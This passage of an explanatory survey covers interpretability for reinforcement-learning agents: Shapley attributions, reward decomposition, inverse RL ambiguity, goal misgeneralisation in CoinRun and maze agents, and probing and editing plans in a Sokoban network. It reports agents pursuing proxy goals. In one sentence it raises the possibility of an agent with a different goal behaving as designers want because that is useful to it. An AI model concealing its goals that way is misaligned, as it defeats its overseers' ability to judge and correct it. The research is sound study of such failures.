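At the second junction, the car gets 9 if it can read the sign. If it can't, it turns at random and averages 4, so the two features share a gain of 5. The first sign lowers the forecast from 8.5 to 8 because it shows that the destination is still far off. On this account, the zeros in noughts and crosses are correct as measures of prediction, since no square helps to forecast a result that never varies.

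The three scores can differ in sign for the same feature. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue helps it choose its next guess and raises its expected return. But the clue lowers the forecast, because it leaves two possible codes, while a different clue would have left only one.

The even split between direction and distance depends on an assumption about what the car does when a feature is hidden. Beechey and colleagues also consider a car that follows the arrow and ignores the distance. If it turns at random whenever the arrow is hidden, the arrow gets all 5 points at the second junction. The averaging method can't distinguish this car from one that reads both features, because each arrow on this route always appears with the same distance. Treating the features as independent would give an unused feature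 zero, but it would require feeding the policy signs that don't exist, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer averaging and warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms, so the accidental correlations that mislead readers of saliency maps remain a problem. The policy π_C is also a hypothetical policy, the closest match to the original that uses only the known features, and it may differ from what the network would do if part of its input were missing.

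Even the method's inventors have misread its results. In the 2023 paper, they accidentally swapped the scores of a taxi's two coordinates and still found a plausible explanation for the swapped scores. The 2025 paper corrects this and attributes the mistake to looking at only some of the feature combinations.

### Making the computation affordable

With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets to evaluate, and each evaluation averages over all the states. Beechey and colleagues describe Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as roughly the limit for exact calculation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train networks to estimate the Shapley values instead. One network predicts the agent's action probabilities from states with some features masked. States that differ only in the masked features give this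 network the same input, so its best prediction is the average of the agent's action probabilities over those states, which is π_C. Another network outputs the Shapley values of all features at once. For outcomes, a further network predicts the return for any combination of state and hidden features, which avoids solving a separate learning problem for each one.

On a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, and the networks that explain behaviour needed about as much training on it as on the version with 24 features. Nobody can calculate the exact values at that size, so the result shows that training converges but not that the explanations are accurate. An Atari screen has thousands of pixels, far more than 36 features, and Beechey and colleagues suggest scoring groups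 of features together in such cases.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

A Q-value is a single number, so it can show that an agent prefers one action without showing what it stands to gain. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into types that people can understand. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gives the example of a strategy game with a positive reward for damage to enemies and a negative one for damage to allies. If C is now the set of types, both the reward and the value are sums over it, as Milani and colleagues write:

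R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent learns a separate value for each type and chooses the action with the highest total. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a case from the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer fends off a burrowing gopher. One type of reward concerns the gopher and the other the ground:

| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
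|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and fire | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | 0.396 | −0.047 | 0.349 |

The agent moves left without firing because its predicted gain from the gopher is larger than its predicted loss on the ground. When there are many types of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a "minimum sufficient explanation", which keeps only the types critical to the preference.

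The designer normally has to choose the types before training, and the explanation can be no more detailed than those types. *TalkToAgent* (2025) automates part of the work by having a language model rewrite the reward function's code so that it returns each component separately. The system also scores how much each state variable contributes to the action value, using a method related to SHAP. If Beechey and colleagues are right, those scores explain the forecast, not the agent's performance.

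The corridor robot has only one type of reward, so its Q-value can't be broken down by reward type. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the value by time step instead. For the robot in cell 1, the 0.729 becomes 0, 0, 0 and 0.729, which shows that the whole value comes from the fourth move. The Q-value alone doesn't show this, because an immediate reward of 0.729 would give the same Q-value.

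### Contrasting two futures

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) call the agent's own policy the fact and the alternative the foil. Their agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of going right as far as the wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user named, which produces a foil policy that follows the suggestion near the current state and gradually returns to the agent's own policy further away. It then simulates both policies for several steps, translates the states the agent passes through into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and reports outcomes that occur under only one policy,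 such as the suggested route ending in a trap.

In a pilot survey with 82 people, most preferred explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of a single action. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best single move in this grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. Contrast itself may help less than expected. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared contrastive explanations of a policy with complete ones that didn't refer to an alternative. The complete ones generally worked better when they were the same length or shorter, and were no worse when they were longer.

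A simulation shows what would happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues want the second, and they prove that one can't always recover it from the values after training. Suppose there were a charger at each end of the corridor. From cell 3, going left and going right would both be worth 0.9, and nothing in the figure of 0.9 would show which charger the robot was heading for. They therefore record the expected futures during training. Alongside the Q-values, they keep a "belief map" H(s, a), which lists how often the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Each experience that updates Q also updates H by the same rule. Multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding up gives back the Q-value:

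Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] · R(s′, a′)

For the robot going right from cell 1, the entries for moving right in cells 1 to 4 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Only the last move earns a reward, which is 1, so the rewards weighted by these entries sum to 0.729.

Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. The second agent's belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust, which explained why it stopped taking cards too early. Simulating its play would not have revealed this error. H matches Q exactly for agents that store their values in a table, but only approximately for deep networks, and Yau and colleagues say the method suits small problems best.

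### Counterfactuals for agents

For a classifier, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would change the label. For example, it might show a rejected applicant how much more income would have secured a loan. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) reviews counterfactual methods for agents. These methods work the same way, generating an altered game screen on which the agent would have acted differently.

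Gajcin and Dusparic argue that counterfactual explanations should vary more than the features of the state. They would also vary the agent's goal, its preference among objectives such as speed and safety, outside events, and the social rules it has to respect. Changing any of these five causes could alter a single action, a plan or the whole policy, which gives fifteen kinds of counterfactual. In their example, a passenger in a self-driving taxi wonders why it is taking a longer route. The taxi is on its way to collect someone else, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger first. If the cause were a blocked road, the counterfactual would change an outside event instead of the goal.

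What counts as a small change is also different for sequential decision makers. Two states may look almost the same but lie many steps apart, so a useful counterfactual should also be close in time. It should also respect the rules of the environment, which may not allow the goal to move.

These are proposals, and most of the fifteen kinds come without a method for generating them. Changing the goal is straightforward if the agent receives its goal as an input, as a taxi receives a destination. The CoinRun agent has no such input, so to say what it would have done with a different goal, someone would first have to find something in the network that acts as a goal and can be changed.

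### Forecasts, causes and the environment

Most of these methods rely on value estimates, which may be wrong. Whether an error matters depends on what the explanation is for. The badly trained blackjack agent overestimates its risk of going bust, and that overestimate is a good explanation of how it plays. But someone deciding whether to let an agent continue needs to know what will really happen, and a value estimate from before the floor was waxed could mislead them.

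A bigger problem is that the agent may not have used the estimate to choose its action. A DQN agent calculates a Q-value for each action and normally takes the action with the highest value, so differences between those values do explain its choice. Agents trained with A2C or PPO have a separate policy output and use their value output only to guide training, so removing the value output afterwards would not change how they act. Splitting its forecast by type of reward would explain a number that the agent did not use to make the decision, unless the network also contains a value signal that the policy relies on, which only experiments on the network can establish.

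Defenders can answer that consequences still explain the action through training. This explains well how the agent acquired a habit, but the habit may no longer serve the same end. "To get the coin" explains why an agent runs to the end of a level during training, but not why agents kept running there after Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin.

Methods that simulate the future also need the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Van der Waa and colleagues allow these to be learned from data if they are unknown, but if the learned model is wrong, the explanation may describe events that would not happen. Even with a correct model, the explanation depends on the environment as well as the agent. For example, waxing the corridor floor changes the expected consequences of the robot's moves even though its network stays the same.

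## The view that behaviour belongs to the agent and its environment together

The ecological view holds that an agent's behaviour normally has to be explained partly by its environment. If waxing the floor changes how a robot moves while its network stays the same, the floor is part of the explanation.

### The ant on the beach

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave the view its best-known example in *The Psychology of Thinking*. An ant walking home across a beach climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes around a pebble, and leaves a winding path. Simon imagines that a friend shown a sketch of the path might take it for the track of an expert skier or of a boat tacking between islands. He argues that the path's complexity comes from the beach. The ant can't see far ahead and deals with each obstacle as it gets there. A machine of the same size with a few simple rules might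 leave a similar track.

Simon meant this as a hypothesis to test by checking whether a few simple properties account for the ant's behaviour on this beach and similar ones. The answer doesn't depend on how complicated the ant is inside, because most of what happens in its cells may make no difference to its route. The same could be true of many of a network's weights. When Simon extended the hypothesis to human thinking, he preferred to count a person's stored memories as part of the environment. This division suits language model agents, since much of their memory is text outside the model's weights.

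The beach explains only part of the ant's path. Simon notes that the path also has an underlying sense of direction, which comes from the ant. An ant with its nest elsewhere would take a different path across the same beach.

### One system instead of two

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer gave the idea a mathematical form. Beer (1995), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction*, models the agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of quantities with a rule for how they change over time, and two such systems are coupled if the state of each affects how the other changes. In simplified notation:

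x′ = f(x, e)

e′ = g(e, x)

Here x is the agent's internal state, e is the state of the environment, and the prime marks a rate of change. Interpretability research on a network studies f, but behaviour is the path that x and e take together, which depends on both f and g. Beer used the framework to design a walking controller for a legged agent and then to analyse how it walked. In a later talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer called the whole brain-body-environment system the proper unit of analysis.

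Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013), in *The situated HKB model*, worked through an example small enough to solve exactly. Their simulated robot climbs towards the peak of a stimulus, such as a light. Its "brain" is one equation for φ, the phase difference between two oscillators:

φ′ = Δω + I − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Δω is the difference between the oscillators' natural frequencies, and a and b set how strongly they are coupled. The input I depends on how fast the stimulus at the sensor is changing. The value of φ drives two motors, which move the robot and so change I.

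The researchers compared this robot with the same equation run without input and with input recorded from a moving robot. The closed-loop dynamics differed in ways the researchers could not deduce from the isolated equation. The activity pattern that accompanied climbing appeared only in the closed loop, even though the recording supplied exactly the same input. In the closed loop, any disturbance to φ also changes the next input, which cannot happen with a recording.

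Most of the tools described so far work on recorded inputs. Patching a single forward pass shows how the patch changes one action. To find out how it changes behaviour, a researcher has to let the agent keep acting with the patch in place.

Even a very simple network can seem to behave differently in different surroundings. Suppose the robot's network always outputs "right". If the charger is at the right-hand end of the corridor, the robot looks skilled. If the charger is at the left-hand end, the robot pushes against the right-hand wall and looks stuck. In a ring-shaped corridor, the robot reaches the charger wherever the charger is, so it seems to be searching for it.

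### Two rewards, one policy

Just as the network alone doesn't determine behaviour, behaviour in one environment doesn't determine the agent's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from an agent's behaviour and tries to work out the reward it is maximising. Consider two rewards for the original corridor, where reaching the charger in cell 5 ends the run:

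R₁: 1 for reaching the charger, 0 for every other step

R₂: −1 for every step until the run ends

Under both rewards, the best policy is to go right from every cell. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one under R₁, and going right ends the run soonest under R₂. No recording from this corridor could therefore distinguish a robot that maximises R₁ from one that maximises R₂. Their behaviour differs if we add an open stairwell in cell 1 that also ends the run. From cell 2, the robot that maximises R₁ still goes right, for a return of 0.81. The robot that maximises R₂ goes left into the stairwell, because this gives a return of −1, whereas walking to the charger gives −2.71.

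*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes two further ambiguities. A constant reward is consistent with anything an agent does, because it makes every policy optimal. Rescaling a reward also leaves behaviour unchanged. More data from the same environment need not help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together the rewards that a learning algorithm could not distinguish even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which changes to a reward leave the best policies unchanged. The ambiguity is often harmless, since someone who only wants to reproduce the best policy can use any reward that leads to it. It becomes dangerous when someone uses the inferred reward to predict behaviour in a new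 place, such as the corridor with the stairwell.

Amin and Singh's remedy is to observe the agent in different environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that such experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only if the agent sees the full state, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and the observer is free to design the environments. They consider these strong assumptions unlikely to hold for language model agents. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with a different goal may still behave as its designers want because doing so is useful to it.

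### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict its behaviour in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which decisions an observer can rule out once the environment changes. They assume that an AI system maximises a known quantity, acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

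In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The hospital now wants to use the system on patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on everything in the training data but imply different choices for the new patients. These are the shares of patients with a good outcome:

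| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose A. Nothing in the training data shows which model the AI has.

The uncertainty comes from the 60% of patients in training who did not already have the blood pressure that the second drug produces. The data don't show how they would do at that level. Under treatment A, 20% of all patients had that blood pressure and did well, so between 20% and 80% would do well if everyone had it. Under treatment B, the same reasoning gives a range from 40% to 100%. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either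 treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and show that whenever it fails, one can construct two models that fit the data and lead to opposite choices.

If the observer knows that some part of the environment will change but not how, behavioural data cannot rule out any decision there. Data from several environments narrow the range of possible decisions. The range widens again if the AI has learned a substitute goal. If nothing is known about how that goal relates to the measured outcome, behaviour gives no information about choices in the new environment.

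### Coins, corners and cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this ambiguity in trained agents. They trained agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, against the wall at the right-hand end of the level, so that reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still played well but generally ran past it to the end of the level.

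The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The coin did have some influence, as agents missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

"The end of the level" could mean the wall or as far right as possible. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But its value estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to that estimate. The reward was for the coin, the value output tracked the wall, and the policy was to go right. In the training levels, all three led to the same behaviour.

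In further experiments with mazes, agents trained with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Other agents, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Nothing in the training mazes favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method. A description of the environment would miss this contribution by the agent.

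Telling a wrong goal from plain incompetence requires a definition. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ. One says that the agent is pursuing some reward R, the other that it is following some fixed rule d without a goal:

p(agent) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p(device) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The weights η represent how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. If reward is low but the first sum is larger, the agent counts as having misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, a path that led competently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for a path on which the agent got stuck. The researchers note that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

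More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to make agents go after coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to do the same by continuing to train in the changed levels, without any information about reward there.

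### Editing the maze network

Researchers who study the insides of networks reply that examining what produces behaviour resolves the uncertainty that behaviour alone leaves about goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes towards the top right corner, and in certain mazes to neither.

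The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square. Using three distances, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. Only the number of steps would matter to an ideal maze solver, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to attract the agent.

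A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. By looking at these channels, the researchers found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in those 11 channels with the same channels' activity from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

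Next, they tried to redirect the agent by hand. They removed the cheese and set a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value at the place where they wanted the agent to go. The agent often went there. To measure how reliably this worked, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t moves along the shortest path to the target:

P(path) = [ π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁) ]^(1/t)

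On 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These figures are per move, so they make the method look more reliable than it is over a whole path. On a ten-move path with exactly these averages, the agent would follow the shortest route without deviating only 1.3% or 2.6% of the time, respectively, though it could still arrive by correcting its mistakes. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

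Steering gave similarly mixed results. Mini and colleagues subtracted the network's activity without cheese from its activity with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The subtraction also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector did nothing. The vector therefore seems to encode the presence of cheese at a particular location rather than a general desire for cheese.

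### What a general agent must contain

According to an extreme version of the ecological view, there is little to find inside the agent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents that are general enough must have such a representation.

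Their theorem concerns environments with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and with fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state, receives its goal as an input and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

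|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose the robot's wheels grip on a waxed cell with probability 0.9, and the robot does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent. If it can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, we can estimate that probability from its policy to within 0.14. With 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.045.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, one could ask the robot to attempt the waxed cell ten times, and let it commit beforehand either to gripping at least eight times or to slipping at least three times. A competent robot commits to the more likely result. By moving the threshold until the robot's choice changes, one can estimate how often its wheels grip. An agent that made all such choices well without any information about the floor would have to guess correctly every time.

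The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. These agents need no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one's policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They also tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't see the full state and to settings with more randomness.

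The result gives researchers a reason to expect capable agents to contain a model of their environment, but it is less helpful than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't apply to the CoinRun and maze agents, which receive no goal as an input. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. And the method is a behavioural experiment that extracts the model from the agent's choices, without examining the network's internals.

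This result is compatible with the limits that Bellot and colleagues proved, because the two concern different kinds of change. Richens and colleagues vary the goal within one environment and recover how that environment works. Bellot and colleagues change the environment, so an observer needs to know which variables the agent treats as causes of which others. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can pursue every goal in one environment perfectly without knowing which of two variables causes the other, if the two always change together.

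### Changing the maze and opening the network

Experiments that vary the environment test the agent and environment together, so they can show how often an agent does something and under what conditions. One agent reaches the cheese in 71.4% of mazes with a fork. Looking at its cheese channels would not have revealed this figure, which depends on the mazes as well as the network. It also would not have shown the agent running through a permeable wall, since nobody would think to look for that in the network before building such a wall. These experiments also work on systems whose weights are secret, but they cover only the environments that someone has thought to try.

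Examining the network's internals can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. When the agent passes the cheese on its way to the corner, it may have failed to detect the cheese, or detected it and gone to the corner anyway. The cheese channels could show which happened. Only internal analysis could show that the network tracks the cheese in at least eleven channels. Anyone trying to remove the behaviour needs to know this, because disabling one channel would leave the others working.

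Mini and colleagues still relied on changing the maze when they studied the agent's internals, and could identify the cheese channels because they had moved the cheese. If the cheese had always been in the corner, they couldn't have told a channel that tracked the cheese from one that tracked the corner. The correlation that hides an agent's goal from an observer can also hide what its features represent. Even with the right labels, the channels show only where the agent is drawn, not whether it plans a route to the cheese before setting off or, like Simon's ant, deals with each turn when it gets there.

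## The view that an agent follows a plan made inside it, and the Sokoban evidence

It matters whether an agent plans ahead or chooses each move as it comes, because a plan would explain many moves at once. If a network works out a sequence of moves, checks where it leads and then follows it, anyone who can read that sequence knows what each move is for. In Pong, a plan for the winning shot would explain the paddle movements that set it up. The plan would also exist before the agent acted on it, so a supervisor could see a bad move coming and stop it. And it would show what the agent is aiming for even when the agent is wrong about what will happen.

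All this depends on the agent having a plan, and a habit can look like a plan from outside. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They count an agent as planning if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A network that only forms sequences might contain a forecast of its own moves that has no effect on them. If the sequences do influence its actions but it doesn't evaluate them, it might be replaying a memorised route.

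The tests do not specify how the agent predicts consequences. Older definitions required an explicit model of the environment, which would rule out model-free agents from the start, because their designers give them neither such a model nor a planning procedure. Bush and colleagues studied a model-free agent. They note that earlier work on a chess network found look-ahead but did not test for a wider ability to plan.

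### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban is a puzzle on a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there permanently. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the effect shows. The agent sees the whole board, nothing happens at random, and the agent receives a small penalty for every step.

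Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on this game that they called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version that most later work examines has three layers. Each layer has a memory with the same height and width as the board, and holds 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network goes through its three layers three times:

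mₜ = f(f(f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ), oₜ), oₜ)

Here m is the memory, o is the encoded observation, and f is one pass through the three layers. The weights are the same in every pass, so the network can repeat an operation as often as needed, and the memory lets it continue from one move to the next.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra time. Their network solved 99% of test levels, and its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on. To test extra time, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start while it kept receiving the same board. It then did about 5% better on levels of medium difficulty, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues retrained the network in *Planning in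 a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and measured a gain of 4.7% with six extra steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues from the same group, reports the same gain from showing the first observation ten times.

If an agent followed a fixed habit, extra passes over an unchanged board should not help it. But behaviour alone could not show that the network had a plan, because extra passes might also help a network without one, for instance by giving information time to spread from one side of the board to the other.

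### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store a plan as a set of notes, one for each square. They looked for two kinds of note: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

A photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever an image classifier does, but the Sokoban labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody knows them until the episode is over. They also change during the episode, because the agent may not use a square again after it has just used it. The researchers ran the agent for 3,000 episodes and then labeled each board with what had happened after it.

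For each layer they trained linear probes. If g is the list of 32 numbers that the layer holds for a square, the probe's score for value k is

lₖ = wₖ · g

and it predicts the value with the highest score. Such a probe has only 160 weights. This matters because a larger probe might work out the route itself from a stored picture of the board. As a further check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation. If the board alone gave the route away, this baseline would do just as well.

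Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which averages a score for each of the five values. Each value's score combines the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The probes on the network scored far above the baseline in all three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probes' input barely raised their scores, though it raised the baseline's considerably. The network therefore seems to keep its information about a square at that square.

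The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few moves, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the arrows first followed a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, the arrows came to match its later behaviour better. This is good evidence that plans form gradually. The evidence that the network evaluates them was weaker at this stage, because it consisted mainly of selected examples.

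### Changing the plan

For the third test, Bush and colleagues wrote a different plan into the memory. They designed levels with a short and a long solution, 200 in which the agent could walk either way and 200 in which it could push a box either way. Left alone, the agent takes the short way. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the vector for the desired direction to the first square of the long one:

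g′ = g + wₖ

They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
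| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits did much worse on average, though their results varied, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. In the examples the researchers show, the edit also changed arrows on squares they had not touched, so that the decoded plan now followed the long route. This is what one would expect if the network builds its plan around the edited squares, but not if the edit only disturbed the next move.

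Taufeeque and colleagues objected that these were easy levels made by hand. Their 2024 paper tested similar edits on about 24,000 cases from the hardest standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, and at least one of the three other directions worked in 82.5%. The first figure is lower partly because the agent appears not to make pushes that would obviously trap a box. Edits to the agent's own direction worked far less often, in 7.1% and 20.7% of cases by the same two measures. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it.

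The plan also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching any box, although every step reduces its reward. Nothing on the board at those steps explains them. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was gaining time to finish its plan. Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early ones. The F1 score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and by 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. When the researchers trained agents that were penalized less for standing still than for moving, those agents replaced many of their circling steps with waiting. Some circles may still be accidents, but most seem to give the agent time to finish its plan.

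### How the plan grows

A probe can show that a plan is present without showing how the network makes it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each a board-sized grid of numbers. The researchers inspected them all and classed 59 as path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Twenty of the path channels concern boxes, ten concern the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Some represent moves in roughly the next ten steps and others represent later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

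The weights that connect the channels are kernels, small grids of numbers that the network applies in the same way at every square. A square's new value therefore depends on its neighbours. The researchers worked out most of the procedure from these weights.

The process starts when kernels that respond to the observation activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent. Extension kernels then lengthen each path by one square at a time. In a "box right" channel, a forward kernel extends paths that started at a box by passing activity to the square on the right, while a backward kernel extends paths that started at a target by passing activity to the square on the left. Other kernels make a path turn by passing activity to the channel for a different direction. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it.

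Walls stop a path because they produce negative activity in the path channels. The extension kernels carry this negative activity back along a path that has hit a wall, just as they carry positive activity along one that is growing. The last few squares of the path fade, and a different path can start from an earlier junction. To test this, the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive in one level, and the plan then ran straight through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same change stopped the adjoining part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure is low partly because negative values also have other uses in those channels.

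The agent settles on one path because, at each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so a slightly stronger direction soon eliminates the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally disappeared within two moves, but both stayed active when the researchers set the kernels connecting "box down" and "box right" to zero. The network then copies the surviving box route into the agent's channels, and a last group of channels picks out the next move from the agent's current square.

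### Removing and editing the channels

To measure how much the agent relies on these channels, the researchers used a modified ablation that erased only the value carried over from the previous step and let the network compute the channel afresh. Setting a channel to zero throughout would also have removed what the network had just computed from the current board. Ablating all 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because ablating a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

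They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, in 10,000 situations, and compared the results with edits based on the earlier probes:

| Plan for | Editing the channels | Editing with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| The agent | 53.2% | 20.7% |

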